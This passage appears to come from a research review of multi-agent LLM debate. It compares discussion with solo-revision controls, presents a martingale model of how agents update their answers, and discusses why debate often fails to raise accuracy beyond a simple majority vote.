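Beating the Round 0 vote wouldn't show that peers helped, because agents in a discussion also get another chance to think. Hao and colleagues separate the two effects with their no-peer control. The table gives the group results for GPT-4o over all 4,900 questions:

| Condition | Majority accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on Round 0 answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
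| Answering again alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| With peers' stances | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| With peers' stances and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Agents that reconsidered alone (second row) gained 1.1 points, exactly as much as agents in the full discussion, so the discussion's gain need not have come from the exchange of arguments. Compared with answering alone, full discussion made 107 majorities newly right and 107 newly wrong. Some of these 214 changes are probably due to chance, since two runs of the same setup would also differ.

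Full discussion used 57% more tokens in total than discussion without peers' reasoning. Both totals include the 3,500 tokens used in Round 0, so the second answers alone took about 3.6 times as many tokens with peers' reasoning as without it.

The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is ±0.59 points across all 4,900 questions, but agents answered only 1,040 of them again. On those questions, the interval is about ±2.8 points, so peers could still have modestly helped or harmed the decision on disputed questions.

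The follow-up by Li and colleagues compared discussion with *private revision*, in which each agent received the discussion prompt with only its own previous reply. Private revision did worse, mostly because ties were counted as wrong. Scoring ties at their expected value reduced the average gap over twelve settings from about 3.0 points to 0.6. Seven of the twelve intervals still favored discussion, so a small benefit from peers probably remains.

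Ties have such a large effect because nothing leads agents to converge when they revise alone. In all twelve settings, private revision turned fewer correct majorities into wrong ones than discussion did, but it turned more of them into ties. Discussion settles ties, but this is useful only if it settles them better than a random choice would, and expected-value scoring tests whether it does.

| | Hao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
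|---|---|---|
| Group | five copies of GPT-4o | three copies of one of ten smaller open models |
| Rounds after Round 0 | one | three |
| What an agent sees when revising alone | its previous answer | its whole previous reply |
| Questions answered again | only those with disagreement | all |
| Advantage of discussion | 0.00 points (±0.59) | 1.4 to 4.8 points, or −0.4 to 1.6 with credit for ties |

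The two experiments share their most important features. Both start every condition from the same saved Round 0 answers, give agents without peers as many calls as agents with peers, and judge the group by its vote. The results are also similar in size once ties receive fair credit, since an average advantage of 0.6 points lies at the edge of the interval that Hao and colleagues found.

The wording of the discussion prompt doesn't explain the gap between private revision and discussion. The prompt includes an instruction to review other experts' reasoning, which might have put agents without peers at a disadvantage. But when Li and colleagues tested a neutral self-review prompt with two models, private revision was still about 2.5 points behind discussion, with ties counted as wrong. Their experiment doesn't show whether one agent that reasoned for longer would match a discussion that used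 the same amount of compute.

Reasoning models don't avoid collapses either. All eleven reasoning settings in the follow-up had both collapses and corrections. When GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, its initial accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.6%, collapses fell from 43 to 33, and corrections fell from 78 to 49. The better initial answers left fewer errors to correct, but most of the risk of collapse remained.

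### Why discussion might not raise expected accuracy

Choi and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion itself. They describe an agent by weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every reply that gave that answer, including its own.

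Suppose the correct answer has weight 3 and a single wrong answer has weight 2, so each of five identical agents is right with probability 60%. On average, three of their five replies are right, and the expected probability after the update is

$$\frac{3+3}{5+5}=60\%.$$

If four replies happen to be right, the probability rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. Over many discussions, the gains and losses cancel out. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a *martingale*. In general, for an agent with total weight $S$ that reads $n$ replies,

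$$E[p_t]=\frac{S\,p_{t-1}+n\,\bar p_{t-1}}{S+n},$$

where $p$ is the agent's probability of being right and $\bar p$ is the average probability among the agents whose replies it reads. The expected value stays the same when $\bar p_{t-1}=p_{t-1}$.

Voting helps in this model. When five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. Exchanging answers once before voting lowers this to 66.7%. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five have updated on the same replies, so an unlucky first round misleads them together.

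The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a right reply is no more persuasive than a wrong one.
- The agents are identical and all read one another. In sparse networks the condition $\bar p=p$ can fail. For mixed models, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result only for the group's average belief, and only if all agents are connected and have equal total weight.
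- For voting to help, the correct answer must be the most probable one. If each agent is right only 40% of the time and there are two options, the five-agent vote is right 31.7% of the time.

The general guarantee for voting applies only to large groups. With four options and a 20-point lead for the correct answer, the group must have more than 100 agents.

As evidence, Choi and colleagues show that average individual accuracy is nearly flat across rounds on most benchmarks. An exception is formal logic, where Qwen's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over the five rounds. The values also start after the first exchange, so they omit the step at which agents first see their peers' answers. A more direct test repeated the next round five times from the same starting point. Average accuracy changed by only 0.5 to 2.3 points per round, which supports the model at least for formal logic in a sparse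 network.

The no-peer control supports the model less. In the model, an agent that rereads only its own answers also keeps the same expected accuracy. But the GPT-4o agents studied by Hao and colleagues improved from 36.9% to 42.2% on disputed questions when they reconsidered alone. Some of this gain may be regression toward GPT-4o's usual answers, because the researchers had selected questions on which answers differed. If the rest is a real improvement, reconsidering has an effect that the model leaves out.

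### What could break the balance

Later researchers mostly treat the flat expectation as a baseline and ask what would change it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief rises if agents take account of one another's confidence and confidence is positively correlated with being right. More varied starting answers raise the initial chance of success but don't change the update. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a "private critique" to the model, an agent's own assessment of the discussion, and shows that belief drifts toward the correct answer if training makes that assessment favor the truth. Both proofs give sufficient conditions, but neither shows that untrained agents meet them. Hu found that confidence and internal activations partly separate right from wrong answers, which suggests that useful but imperfect signals exist.

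Choi and colleagues tried to improve debate by changing how agents update their answers. After five rounds of ordinary debate, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.8% accuracy. The average rose to 75.2% when agents that agreed with the previous majority kept their answers, and to 75.8% when each agent instead copied the majority 30% of the time. Both results were still below the 76.9% from a plain vote with no debate. Preventing agents from changing correct answers raised the average to 82.9%, but that requires knowing which answers are correct.

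Accuracy can also stay flat because few majorities change. In the logic puzzles studied in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), more than 97% of agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer, and groups relatively rarely overturned a wrong majority. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, by contrast, many decisions changed, but the 107 gains and 107 losses canceled out. The two-by-two table distinguishes these cases, which look the same when only accuracy is reported.

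The starting answers limit what discussion can add. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that real debates can depart from the flat baseline and gain more when correct proposals are available at the start. Even then, the group has to select the right one. For *M3MAD-Bench*, the researchers reviewed 100 failed discussions by hand. In 65% of them, agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17%, the correct answer appeared during the discussion, but the final decision step did not select it.
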